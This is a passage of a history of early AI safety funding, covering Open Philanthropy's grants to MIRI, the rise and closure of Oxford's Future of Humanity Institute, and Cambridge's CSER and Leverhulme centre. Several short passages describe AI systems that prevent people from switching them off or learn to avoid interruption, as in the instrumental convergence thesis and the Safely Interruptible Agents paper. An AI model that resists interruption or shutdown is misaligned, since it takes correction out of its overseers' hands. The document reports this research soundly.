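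Dewey separately spent about 100 hours, including many conversations with MIRI's staff, trying to understand the agenda and how it was supposed to make AI safer. He, Beckstead, Karnofsky and the advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, whose outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, the advisers considered all five items together comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They thought a supervised student would be substantially faster.

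This comparison is rough, and in some ways unfair to MIRI. The five items were weighted towards the work of recent hires, and almost nobody had been able to study the best of them. But MIRI had chosen them as good examples of its work, and it spent $1.65 million in 2015. Even after the cost of workshops and other activities, that budget could have supported many graduate students.

The advisers were also generally unconvinced that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk, though some thought it could help. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

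This judgement has held up well, since the leading AI systems of the following decade were all built on deep learning. Soares set out an answer to it two years later. He thought that an AI built on the same principles as existing systems would be too opaque to align, meaning that nobody could reliably direct it at its intended goals, however much work went into making it robust. If he is right, the field needed different foundations whether or not deep learning was succeeding. But somebody would still have had to finish those foundations and persuade developers to use them before existing methods produced advanced AI.

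### Why Open Philanthropy gave $500,000

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers, but decided against it mainly because of doubts about agent foundations. Its staff thought they could make a case for any amount between nothing and $1.5 million a year, and chose $500,000 to signal that they saw substantial value in MIRI but did not fully endorse it. That amount was also about what they expected to give to fairly strong academic applicants in the field.

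Some of their reasons concerned uncertainty. Few people were qualified to judge the research, and Christiano, who had thought about the subject the longest, was also the most optimistic about it. If the reviewers were wrong, the loss could be large, because MIRI was less likely than other groups to get money from traditional sources. MIRI had also just started a second agenda, led by Jessica Taylor, on systems closer to existing machine learning, which had produced too little to review.

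Open Philanthropy also had reasons for funding MIRI that had little to do with the papers. It credited MIRI with describing in depth, as early as 2001, the problem of giving an AI the right values. Very few others were paying attention then, and the advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for this. They also thought MIRI brought new people into the field and was useful as a pessimistic voice within it. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

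However, Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI often communicated undiplomatically, and that this had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem or afraid of being linked with MIRI if they worked on it. It was also concerned that only one recent hire, Taylor, had much hands-on experience with machine learning.

Before the review, MIRI predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had much more time for discussion than was available. The reviews were mostly as predicted, but this is no evidence in MIRI's favour, because by its own account a poor agenda would have got the same reception. The prediction does show how hard MIRI was to evaluate. If experts can't recognise good work of this kind from the papers, a funder has to rely on trust or long acquaintance.

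In MIRI's response (MIRI 2016), Soares said his predictions had been low-confidence and called the criticisms reasonable, meaning that he either agreed with them or thought it would take a longer conversation to settle the matter. He objected mainly that two of the papers the reviewers had found unimportant and unpromising had led directly to logical induction. He suggested that either MIRI had explained them badly or their importance was hard to judge from the papers alone.

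### The larger grant of 2017

Open Philanthropy had planned to reassess MIRI in depth after two years, but in October 2017, about a year after announcing its first grant, it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher, whom it did not name, who was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the field. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of comparable standing who was as excited about MIRI's research. It had also made more grants for AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement. It now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget, which was Open Philanthropy's usual limit.

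The enthusiastic reader had seen the finished result, while the earlier reviewers, most of whom were unimpressed, had seen the preliminary papers. This gave some support to Soares's objection and made one favourable review a better reason to multiply the grant than it may seem. The balance of its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it now thought there was a much stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, partly because it was so different from everyone else's. Dewey had published his own doubts in July, arguing that it might be more practical for AI systems to learn from human behaviour.

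Work on Taylor's machine learning agenda, one of the hopes behind the first grant, had mostly stopped. According to Timelines Wiki, Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire, who also worked on the agenda, left in 2017, and a third researcher, Andrew Critch, took leave. MIRI had also found this agenda's problems less tractable than those in its other agendas.

### Keeping the research private

MIRI had started other projects in 2017, which involved much more programming. One was a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the method of training a neural network through many small adjustments. MIRI hoped to find a method that people could understand and direct from the start. It released almost no technical details. In November 2018 Soares announced that most of MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the organisation unless somebody decided to release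 them, usually because they expected a particular benefit to safety. MIRI had been moving towards this policy since early 2017.

Soares worried that a better understanding of how to direct an AI might also help people build more powerful ones. He compared two advances in mathematics. Interval arithmetic keeps track of rounding errors in a calculation, and it doesn't make computers any faster. Probability theory alone can't recognise a picture of a cat, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning methods that can. Soares thought MIRI should share its ideas widely if they were like interval arithmetic, but he thought it very difficult to know in advance whether they were.

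Soares also gave more practical reasons for secrecy. Researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might be dangerous to publish, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Explaining half-finished ideas took time, and few outsiders seemed to benefit. Soares acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder to recruit people, get feedback, work with others and convince donors. He said MIRI could now accept these drawbacks partly because it was less short of money than before.

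The policy also removed the kind of evidence that had changed Open Philanthropy's mind a year earlier, when an expert had read a finished paper. MIRI rated its public results for 2018 at 1 or 2 out of 5 in each of five categories, and below its own forecast in three of them. It warned that these scores were a poor measure of its overall progress, because it had kept more of the work private than it expected. Outsiders could not check MIRI's report that progress on the private projects was "steady and significant", though considerably slower than it would have liked.

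Funders kept giving to MIRI anyway. Good Ventures, the foundation behind Open Philanthropy's grants, lists the 2019 award of $2,652,500 as general support for research, workshops, internships and a summer programme. Timelines Wiki has a lower figure of $2,112,500, perhaps from before an increase. According to the wiki, a committee that also set grants for other effective altruist organisations made the decision, so the award may not reflect a fresh judgement of the research. Open Philanthropy's awards to MIRI from 2016 to 2019 came to about $7.05 million, including $150,000 in 2018 for people retraining in AI safety. Contributions from private donors fell by about $1 million in 2019, but in 2021 an anonymous cryptocurrency investor who had given before donated about $15.6 million, as described in MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021).

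In December 2020 MIRI announced that the private research push it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, and that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. This verdict did not cover agent foundations, and Garrabrant published a new mathematical approach to cause and effect in 2021. But MIRI as a whole became steadily more pessimistic. With the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* it turned towards policy and public outreach, and it set up an AI governance research team. By then, according to Longterm Wiki, MIRI considered alignment research extremely unlikely to succeed in time. Open Philanthropy's advisers had judged agent foundations similarly in 2016, but MIRI's judgement covered the whole field, including the machine learning approaches the advisers had preferred.

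## The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford

FHI shared many of MIRI's concerns, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote a paper together on the ethics of AI. MIRI could hire anyone its donors would pay for, but FHI needed Oxford to employ its staff and handle its money. FHI was short of funds for most of its first ten years, but after 2018 it had more than it managed to spend.

### James Martin's gift

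In the early 2000s Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy when Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, told him that the IT entrepreneur James Martin was planning to pay for research on the future. Bostrom made his case to the university's fundraisers. The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, also repeats a story that Oxford sat Bostrom next to Martin at a dinner for donors. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of it paid for FHI, at first for three years.

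Bostrom hired three salaried researchers, including Sandberg. Academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and FHI began with none of these. Sandberg thinks Martin's role is hard to overstate.

Martin's school gave FHI £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, less than £190,000 a year for a director and three researchers, so FHI also applied for academic grants. It spent its first years largely on the ethics of human enhancement because its EU grant was for that work. Oxford's share of the EU project was about improving people's ability to think. Sandberg says the staff tried to produce the promised "deliverables" while protecting some time for the questions they cared about.

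Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books. Some outsiders complained that this work lacked focus. In a reply quoted by Sandberg, someone at FHI blamed the lack of unrestricted money. Without private donors, the reply explained, FHI had to do less relevant work to win grants, and that work might then discourage private donors from giving.

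Bostrom and Sandberg would probably have studied enhancement even without the grants, since both had belonged to the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists. They also worked on other subjects. In 2008 FHI held a conference on global catastrophic risks, where Yudkowsky spoke. That same year, Sandberg and Bostrom published a "roadmap" for copying a human brain into a computer.

The insurer Amlin had a similar influence from 2013. Insurers rely on the same few imperfect models of catastrophes, so a mistake in one model could hurt the whole industry at once. Amlin paid FHI £0.9 million over four years to study this danger, and in 2015 the work produced a scoring system for it. Sandberg calls the research useful but "not a natural fit", and FHI later handed it to another Oxford institute.

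### *Superintelligence*

By 2010 FHI's researchers had come to think that human enhancement would matter much less in the coming years than AI and catastrophic risk. Bostrom had started a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI kept growing. A study group at FHI discussed his drafts and wrote its own papers. The chapter became a separate book, *Superintelligence*, published in 2014.

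The book relies on two claims Bostrom made in a 2012 paper. The "orthogonality thesis" is that a machine can combine high intelligence with almost any goal, so making it more intelligent does not necessarily make it kinder. The "instrumental convergence thesis" is that machines with very different goals have reasons to do some of the same things, such as gathering resources and preventing people from switching them off. In Bostrom's best-known example, which resembles the giant calculator he imagined in 2002, an AI whose task is to increase a factory's output of paperclips turns the Earth into paperclip factories.

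*Superintelligence* became a *New York Times* bestseller, and Musk and Bill Gates praised it. Sandberg reports that FHI's funding rose substantially after the book's success. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) also links FHI's growth to the book and announces a £1 million grant from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition, which Musk and Open Philanthropy funded.

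However, an open letter that many leading AI researchers signed in January 2015 could also have moved Musk. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* credits the letter rather than the book. The letter came only months after the book, so it is hard to separate their effects. The evidence is clearer for Open Philanthropy, which called *Superintelligence* FHI's most significant output when it made its first large grant in 2017, and hoped the money would help Bostrom produce more.

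The book may also have encouraged people to build the technology it warned about. Sam Altman, later the head of OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on AI risk. Ough (2025) suggests in *The Misfit Prodigy* that company leaders like Altman might have been less alert to the power of advanced AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. Nobody can measure this effect. Bostrom told Ough it was too early to say whether FHI had been a success.

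### The AI projects

FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI, the Winter Intelligence Conference, in January 2011. Bostrom circulated an early manuscript of his book there, and Demis Hassabis, who had recently co-founded DeepMind, gave a talk. FHI held a second conference in December 2012, alongside an established meeting of researchers who wanted to build general AI. In September 2013 it hosted a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the main address. By comparison, the Singularity Institute had mostly spoken to technology enthusiasts at its Summits.

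FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Dewey later moved to Open Philanthropy, where he reviewed MIRI's research. Armstrong stayed, and in 2016 he and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind published *Safely Interruptible Agents*. A program that learns from rewards may learn to avoid being interrupted by people if interruptions reduce its reward. Orseau and Armstrong showed that some standard learning methods do not have this problem and that programmers can adapt others to avoid it. Hundreds of news articles covered the paper.

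Owain Evans, another FHI researcher, won a grant in the 2015 competition to study how a machine could infer what people want from their choices. Existing methods assumed that people always choose what is best for them. But people procrastinate and act on impulse, so a machine using these methods could conclude that they want the results of their mistakes. Evans planned to make the methods account for such weaknesses. FHI still did little machine learning work, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy thought FHI's technical proficiency in the subject was somewhat limited, though it liked the recent hires. Jan Leike, a researcher who spent time at FHI, later helped develop the method of training language models on people's judgements of the models' answers.

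The Strategic AI Research Centre was a joint project with Cambridge and received the largest grant in the 2015 competition, $1.5 million. According to Kumar's *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (2016), its purpose was to develop policies that governments and companies could use before superhuman AI arrived. The applicants argued that some safety strategies could take decades to put in place, and that policy on nuclear fission had often come too late.

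Bostrom wrote a paper for the centre on what might happen if AI developers shared their work openly, and Toby Ord drafted one on the lessons of the atomic bomb. The centre also held workshops on controlling AI and on responsible development. Some of its work took a long time to reach the public. Ord had a draft in April 2016, but the Future of Humanity Institute's list of key papers dates the finished version to 2022. Slow publication seems to have been a wider problem. When staff listed threats to FHI's survival in 2019, one suggested that too much of its research was staying in private Google documents. Ten people endorsed the suggestion, and the others received at most 15 votes each.

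Carrick Flynn had been helping Allan Dafoe, then at Yale, set up a research group on the global politics of AI, and in 2017 Dafoe joined FHI to establish its Governance of AI Program. Its researchers studied how AI might develop, how governments and companies would compete over it, and what kind of international arrangement could keep it safe. In March 2018 the programme published *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a report on China's national AI strategy. Other researchers studied how private companies would deal with governments, since companies were leading AI research. Jade Leung, who worked on this, told an interviewer that the team did not yet have robust policy recommendations for the near term because too much was still uncertain. The programme became FHI's largest team and left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent organisation.

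Opinions of FHI's research differ. Open Philanthropy knew of no other group with a comparable record on strategic questions about AI. Baum told Ough that FHI had backed its public prominence with significant research, although he thought the picture of a single machine taking over the world looked outdated. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, said that a good part of the work was of low quality, and perhaps harmful, because it treated AI, disease and climate change as separate dangers and neglected the institutions that produce them all. Open Philanthropy was about to become FHI's main funder and Cremer had left disillusioned, so neither is neutral.

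### Income

Sandberg gives FHI's income from the Martin School, Amlin and private donors before 2016. The table adds the larger grants that came later:

| Source | Period or year of award | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Martin School, future technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| Private donor, supplement to that programme | 2012–2014 | £225,000 |
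| Amlin | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private individuals | Before 2016 | £760,000 |
| Future of Life Institute competition | 2015 | $1.8 million |
| European Research Council | 2015 | €2 million |
| Open Philanthropy, biosecurity | 2016 | £88,922 |
| Open Philanthropy, general support | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy, global catastrophic risks | 2018 | Up to £13.3 million |

The first five rows add up to £4.2 million or £4.4 million, depending on whether the £760,000 already includes the supplement. Over the eleven years from 2006 to 2016, they average between £380,000 and £400,000 a year. The true average was probably higher, because Sandberg attributes all the income of this period to the Martin School, Amlin and private donors, which leaves out the EU grant. Adding the 2015 and 2016 awards in full brings the total to about £7 million, or roughly £640,000 a year, though FHI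 spent much of the money from those awards later.

The 2018 award was worth up to £4.4 million a year for three years, about seven times the higher average and eleven times the lower one. It was also more than four times the roughly £1 million that FHI was receiving and spending each year by early 2017.

Much of this money did not pay for AI safety. The Martin School's future technology programme supported Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that 47% of jobs were at risk from automation, which is about employment. The European award was for finding a better guide to uncertain dangers than the precautionary principle, and CORDIS, the EU's research database, lists AI as one of its three case studies, with geoengineering and biotechnology. The 2018 award also covered biosecurity and broader research on humanity's long-term future. Sandberg's figure of $1.8 million in competition money for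 FHI researchers appears to include the whole grant for the joint centre, so adding Cambridge's share to the field's total income would count it twice.

Open Philanthropy's first large grant to FHI, worth £1.6 million, was meant to free it from the problems of academic funding. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) explains that most of FHI's income came from academic grants, which were large, irregular and hard to predict. FHI therefore planned to put £1 million of the new grant into its reserves, which stood at about £327,000. It could then offer jobs without waiting to hear about a grant, or keep paying researchers between grants.

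Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, knew FHI well and had written one of the papers on its list of key work. He still thought that doubling its budget might produce much less than double the value. Bostrom did a substantial share of FHI's most important research, but other funders already paid for his work, and he gave junior researchers little guidance. The 2018 award partly avoided this problem because its largest parts funded teams led by other people: Dafoe's programme, the biosecurity group, and a new training scheme under the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt.

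### Why so much of the 2018 award went unspent

Open Philanthropy committed £6 million of its £13.3 million in funding at the start and set aside the rest for recruiting staff, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018). Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute*, last updated in January 2021, gives a maximum of £13.4 million, of which Open Philanthropy had committed $12.25 million (between £9 million and £10 million at the exchange rates of the time). The remaining £4 million or so depended on FHI's success in hiring.

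Sandberg says much of the award went unspent but gives no figure. If he is including money that Open Philanthropy never released, Oxford held less unspent money than his account suggests.

FHI grew at first, reaching about 40 staff just before the pandemic. A floor plan from October 2019 shows its offices at their most crowded. But people with the right interests were hard to find. FHI thought many applicants were too attached to narrow topics, so Cotton-Barratt's Research Scholars Programme gave young researchers two years to explore. New staff also had to accept Oxford's pay scales.

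FHI's main obstacle was administrative. The Faculty of Philosophy handled its appointments but had little capacity for them. By this time FHI was larger than the faculty and employed far more non-philosophers than philosophers. Even small sums took a lot of work. After a funder and the university had both approved one small grant, FHI's staff had to read and write 308 emails before they could use the money. They jokingly made this a unit of effort, "the Oxford". A hiring freeze began in 2020, which left FHI unable to spend money intended for new staff.

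When Open Philanthropy published its reservations in 2017, it asked whether FHI would use new researchers well, but did not question the university's ability to process the money. It apparently did not expect hiring researchers to become the problem. It later adapted by giving $400,000 for FHI's administration through an outside charity. In all, it awarded FHI $20.4 million, including $14.4 million in the grants of 2016 to 2018.

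### The freeze and the closure

The freeze covered fundraising and hiring. Sandberg calls FHI's last years a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", and every former staff member Ough interviewed believed the restrictions were meant to throttle FHI's work. The restrictions were not absolute, since the university sometimes agreed to hiring exceptions, and Open Philanthropy lists a $3.1 million grant for the scholars programme in 2021. But Jan Kulveit, who ran a COVID-19 forecasting project at FHI, told Ough that a donor had offered to pay to expand it worldwide. Accepting the money proved too difficult, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

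Oxford has not publicly explained the freeze. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the faculty in 2018, declined to comment to Ough, and the university answered detailed questions with a general statement that it regularly reviews "the best structures for conducting our academic research". Most of the available account therefore comes from FHI's side. Ough's article appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine that Open Philanthropy also funds.

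Even so, some of the sharpest criticism of FHI came from its own people. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator there, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff annoyed the university by using Gmail for work and travelling without risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty kept receiving the bill. Bostrom spent little time on relations with the faculty. When Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021, he wrote Bostrom a letter criticising him for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with Oxford. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom thought it set FHI back by about a year.

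The faculty and FHI also disagreed about what counted as good work. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, said that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. FHI had accepted the faculty's standards while it needed academic grants. Unrestricted donations gave it more freedom to choose its own research, which probably strained its relations with the faculty. The Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional research group in the same faculty, outlived FHI, so an interest in the far future was not enough to make the faculty close an institute.

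FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which staff said the university did not take well. Staff also considered appointing a chief executive, joining a college, moving to the physics faculty or leaving Oxford altogether, but many were reluctant to give up the university's name. By June 2022, FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size.

In January 2023 Bostrom published a 1996 email in which he had used a racial slur and written that black people were less intelligent than white people. He apologised for the email, which he published after learning that Émile Torres, Beard's co-author on the history of the field, was about to release it. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and that August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. The email damaged FHI's reputation, but it cannot have caused the freeze, which began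 more than two years earlier. Bostrom says the university told him that the email played no part in the closure either.

In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. According to Bostrom, the university said it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. He described the closure to *The Guardian* as "death by bureaucracy". Within four months Oxford announced a new Human-Centered AI Lab in the Faculty of Philosophy, with entirely different staff.

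## The two Cambridge centres

Unlike FHI, which ended with money it could not spend, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge began with too little money. The press was writing about it almost three years before its first researchers started work.

### The founders

In 2011 the philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn and asked what he did these days. Tallinn said he spent much of his time trying to get people to take the risks of AI seriously, and that in his pessimistic moments he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than of cancer or heart disease. Price (2013) recalls in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* that he knew the idea but had never met anyone who found it so pressing, let alone someone who had spent his career in computing.

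Price was about to take up a chair at Cambridge, where he already knew the astronomer Martin Rees. Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, had written about catastrophic risks and worried most about biotechnology. Tallinn came to Cambridge to give a public lecture, and the three men agreed to set up a centre. Price dates its start to June 2012, when its website went up (Hebden 2015, *Playing with Technological Dominoes*). The university announced the plan that November.

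The founders concentrated on dangers that people create and left out asteroids and volcanoes, which Price considered better studied and probably less serious. Under Rees's influence, the centre took on synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering as well as AI.

Price said he had no great expertise on AI and had not seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn had been in the taxi. He still thought the danger was possible. He argued that human intelligence is what evolution could achieve with a brain that has to fit through the birth canal and run on very little energy, and that machines do not share these limits. People control their environment through their intelligence, and he saw no good reason to be confident that they would come through in reasonable shape if machines overtook them. He asked anyone who thought machines could not overtake people to say how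 far machines could get, perhaps to the level of a fish or an early mammal, and what biology did next that no machine could do. This is a decent argument that the danger is possible, but it doesn't show how likely it is or when it might arrive.

### Ridicule and doubt

The BBC article *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* included a picture from *The Terminator*. *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, collected similar headlines, including one about a "Terminator centre".

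In the University of Cambridge's own announcement, Price admitted that some of the ideas could seem like science fiction, but said that was part of the reason for the centre. He argued that if the risks were significant, it was an additional danger that serious researchers avoided them for social reasons, and that Cambridge could make the subject respectable. The founders also recruited famous advisers, including the physicist Stephen Hawking and the geneticist George Church. Price told Hebden that they had deliberately chosen very well-respected people "to counter any perception of flakiness". By 2015 he thought AI risk had become much more mainstream, partly thanks to CSER. CSER may have helped, but *Superintelligence* and the AI researchers' open letter came out in the same period and probably did more.

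Some academics were unconvinced. Joyce Tait, who studies regulation at the Innogen Institute in Edinburgh, told *Science* in 2018 that most of the field's scenarios were wildly unlikely and that the only true existential threat was nuclear war. The psychologist Steven Pinker called existential risk a "useless category" and warned that fear of imaginary disasters could distract people from climate change and nuclear war.

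In the same article Price replied that science had basically ignored the subject. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Science Magazine on existential risk* (2018), complained that Pinker was recycling one-liners. He preferred the physicist Max Tegmark's point, made to *Science*, that people have usually made technology safe by learning from accidents, as when car crashes led to seat belts, but cannot learn from an accident that kills everyone. Price later summed up his own position in the slogan *Big bang, low bar* (2023), meaning that the more damage a risk could do, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously.

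Price's slogan is only a partial answer to Tait. It gives a reason to look into unlikely catastrophes, but people can imagine countless catastrophes, so someone still has to judge which are likely enough to study. Pinker's complaint fits CSER poorly, because the centre also worked on climate change and in 2016 was backing a fellowship application on nuclear disarmament.

### Three years without a research team

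The founders announced the centre before they had long-term funding or a building. By August 2013 Tallinn had given seed money, which *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study* describes as paying for lectures, workshops, publicity and grant-writing. The money also paid for part of Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's time while he was a manager at FHI. Cambridge's humanities research centre gave the new centre a home. Matt Wage, who worked in finance, and the investor Victoria Elenowitz later gave enough for another year of similar activities.

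CSER planned to pay its researchers with money from the European Research Council. In January 2013 it applied for funding for a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk", with Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta among its leaders. The reviewers ranked the application highly, but it failed in the final round. An application to Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council ended the same way. The centre attributed the European rejection to having asked for a lot of money for work outside the traditional disciplines. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Hebden that people wrongly assumed a university would simply give money to a centre with famous founders.

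The position changed in 2015. Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Curriculum Vitae*, lists four grants:

| Project | Amount | Funder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Managing Extreme Technological Risks | £1.8 million | Templeton World Charity Foundation |
| Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk | £0.8 million | Several sources |
| Extreme Technological Risk and the Global Environment | £0.3 million | Not named |
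| Joint AI policy centre with Oxford | £1 million, shared | Future of Life Institute |

The £0.8 million project came first. CSER advertised up to four research posts for it that spring and hired three people, the first of whom started in September 2015. The largest grant paid for the next round of posts. Templeton World Charity Foundation's page for that grant, *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, lists $2,744,668 for October 2015 to September 2018. Excluding the joint centre, the grants total £2.9 million, or roughly £1 million a year if CSER spent them all over three years.

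Researchers had doubts about a subject that had no discipline of its own. One reader of Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Postdoctoral research positions at CSER (Cambridge, UK)* asked who would supervise the new staff, where they would publish and what jobs they could get next. The reader couldn't tell which department should handle "All the things that might possibly go wrong that would make us all die". Price replied that most would publish in the journals of their home fields and build careers there, which would also spread concern about these risks. This was a sensible way to protect young academics, but they had to satisfy their home disciplines as well as the centre.

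### AI beside the other risks

By August 2016 CSER had grown from one researcher to eight. Yang Liu was the only new researcher whose main subject was AI, according to *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2016). Liu worked with Price on decision theory, the study of how an ideal agent should choose, and CSER hoped he would connect MIRI's research with academics who had relevant skills. His colleagues studied biotechnology, disaster law, population ethics, the culture of science and methods for spotting new dangers early.

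A small group of experts was also trying to define milestones in AI progress. The centre planned technical safety research with Adrian Weller of Cambridge's machine learning group and a project on autonomous weapons with international lawyers. It helped organise the Future of Life Institute's first AI conference in January 2015.

AI was a more awkward subject for CSER than disease, where researchers could debate real experiments and check each other's estimates. In early 2015 CSER hosted a debate about experiments that made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch multiplied the small chance of a laboratory accident by the deaths a pandemic could cause, and calculated an expected toll of at least 2,000 deaths for each year a laboratory did this work. Derek Smith, one of the biologists behind the research, argued that it was essential for judging whether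 to prepare for a natural pandemic. On AI, Ó hÉigeartaigh told Hebden that some leading developers expected human-level machines within 30 to 40 years, while others thought they could take 300.

CSER stayed small. In January 2018 *Science* reported that a dozen people worked there in "little more than a large room" near the university's occupational health service (the passage appears in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Could science destroy the world*, 2018). CSER's *About us* later lists a team of fourteen and gives AI as one of four areas of research, so perhaps only between a seventh and a quarter of the centre's income belongs in a total for AI safety.

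### The report on malicious uses

CSER's best-known work on AI before 2020 was a joint project with FHI and others. *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI* (Cussins, 2018) describes how it began with a two-day workshop in Oxford in 2017 and became a 100-page report by 26 authors from 14 institutions. The report lists its authors in order of contribution, with Miles Brundage of FHI first and Shahar Avin of CSER second. The others included Ó hÉigeartaigh and Simon Beard of CSER, and Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI.

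Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, asked how criminals, terrorists and hostile states could use AI to attack computers, people and political systems. They expected rapid growth over the following decade in cybercrime, the misuse of drones, and the use of automated accounts to manipulate elections and the news. They made four recommendations to researchers and others, and proposed further research on defences. They left open whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the long run.

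Hundreds of news outlets, including the *New York Times* and the BBC, covered *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The report was received much better than CSER had been in 2012, but its subject was also much easier to accept. A criminal with a drone is a familiar danger, and none of the main warnings depended on a machine cleverer than people. Most of the attacks it described would fall far short of ending humanity. The report is evidence that existential-risk researchers could do influential work on AI policy, but it is hard to count all of it as research on existential risk.

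### The Leverhulme Centre

While CSER was hiring its first team, it was helping to plan a second centre. In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust awarded Cambridge £10 million for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, more than three times CSER's total grants. Staff at CSER and the humanities research centre had developed the proposal, and Price became director. The new centre opened in October 2016, so some histories date it to 2015 and others to 2016.

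Cambridge's partners were teams at Oxford under Bostrom, at Imperial College London under Murray Shanahan, and at the University of California, Berkeley, under the AI researcher Stuart Russell. *Pioneering intelligent futures*, from Trinity College, Cambridge, describes a ten-year programme, so the grant was worth about £1 million a year across the four universities.

CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) promised research on the short- and long-term opportunities and challenges of AI. It quoted Hawking's view that human-level AI would probably be the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity. But the centre's remit also covered practical and philosophical questions about machines far below that level.

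Probably only a minority of the work concerned catastrophic risk. The first five research posts planned at Cambridge were in technical AI safety, forecasting the path of AI progress, policy and responsible innovation, and philosophy. Only the first is clearly about safety, and even that can mean ordinary reliability. Ó hÉigeartaigh also expected to seek more money for safety and governance projects at the new centre, which suggests that the £10 million did not cover all the work he wanted in those areas. Bostrom's and Russell's parts may have focused more on extreme risks.

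If the centre spent its grant at an even rate, it had spent a little over £3 million by the end of 2019. Only part of that can count as AI safety spending, and some of that part may already be included in the income of the Oxford and Berkeley centres.

### What academic funders would pay for

A group at Cambridge failed to get public money from the European Research Council for a new science of existential risk, then got £10 million from a private funder, the Leverhulme Trust, for a centre on the future of intelligence. The second proposal was easier to support because it covered one technology, had obvious uses for computer scientists and philosophers, and addressed benefits as well as dangers. The Leverhulme Trust had also asked for "bold, disruptive thinking", whereas the group believed the lack of a traditional discipline had counted against its earlier proposal.

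The subject of extinction did not put off every established funder. Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for CSER's largest project, whose stated aim is to reduce the risk that humanity's own technology will eventually drive it extinct. Timing also matters, because the public funders decided before AI risk became respectable and the Leverhulme Trust decided afterwards. Only two refusals are known, both of highly ranked applications, so it is hard to say that public funders rejected the field on principle.

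In 2016 Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that most of CSER's grants did not allow him to hire people for project management, communications, fundraising or administration, and that the lack of such staff was holding the centre back. The first successful grants leaned heavily towards philosophy and social science, partly because of the founders' reputations and contacts. He wanted more scientists and technologists. Without new money, the centre's funding would have ended in September 2018.

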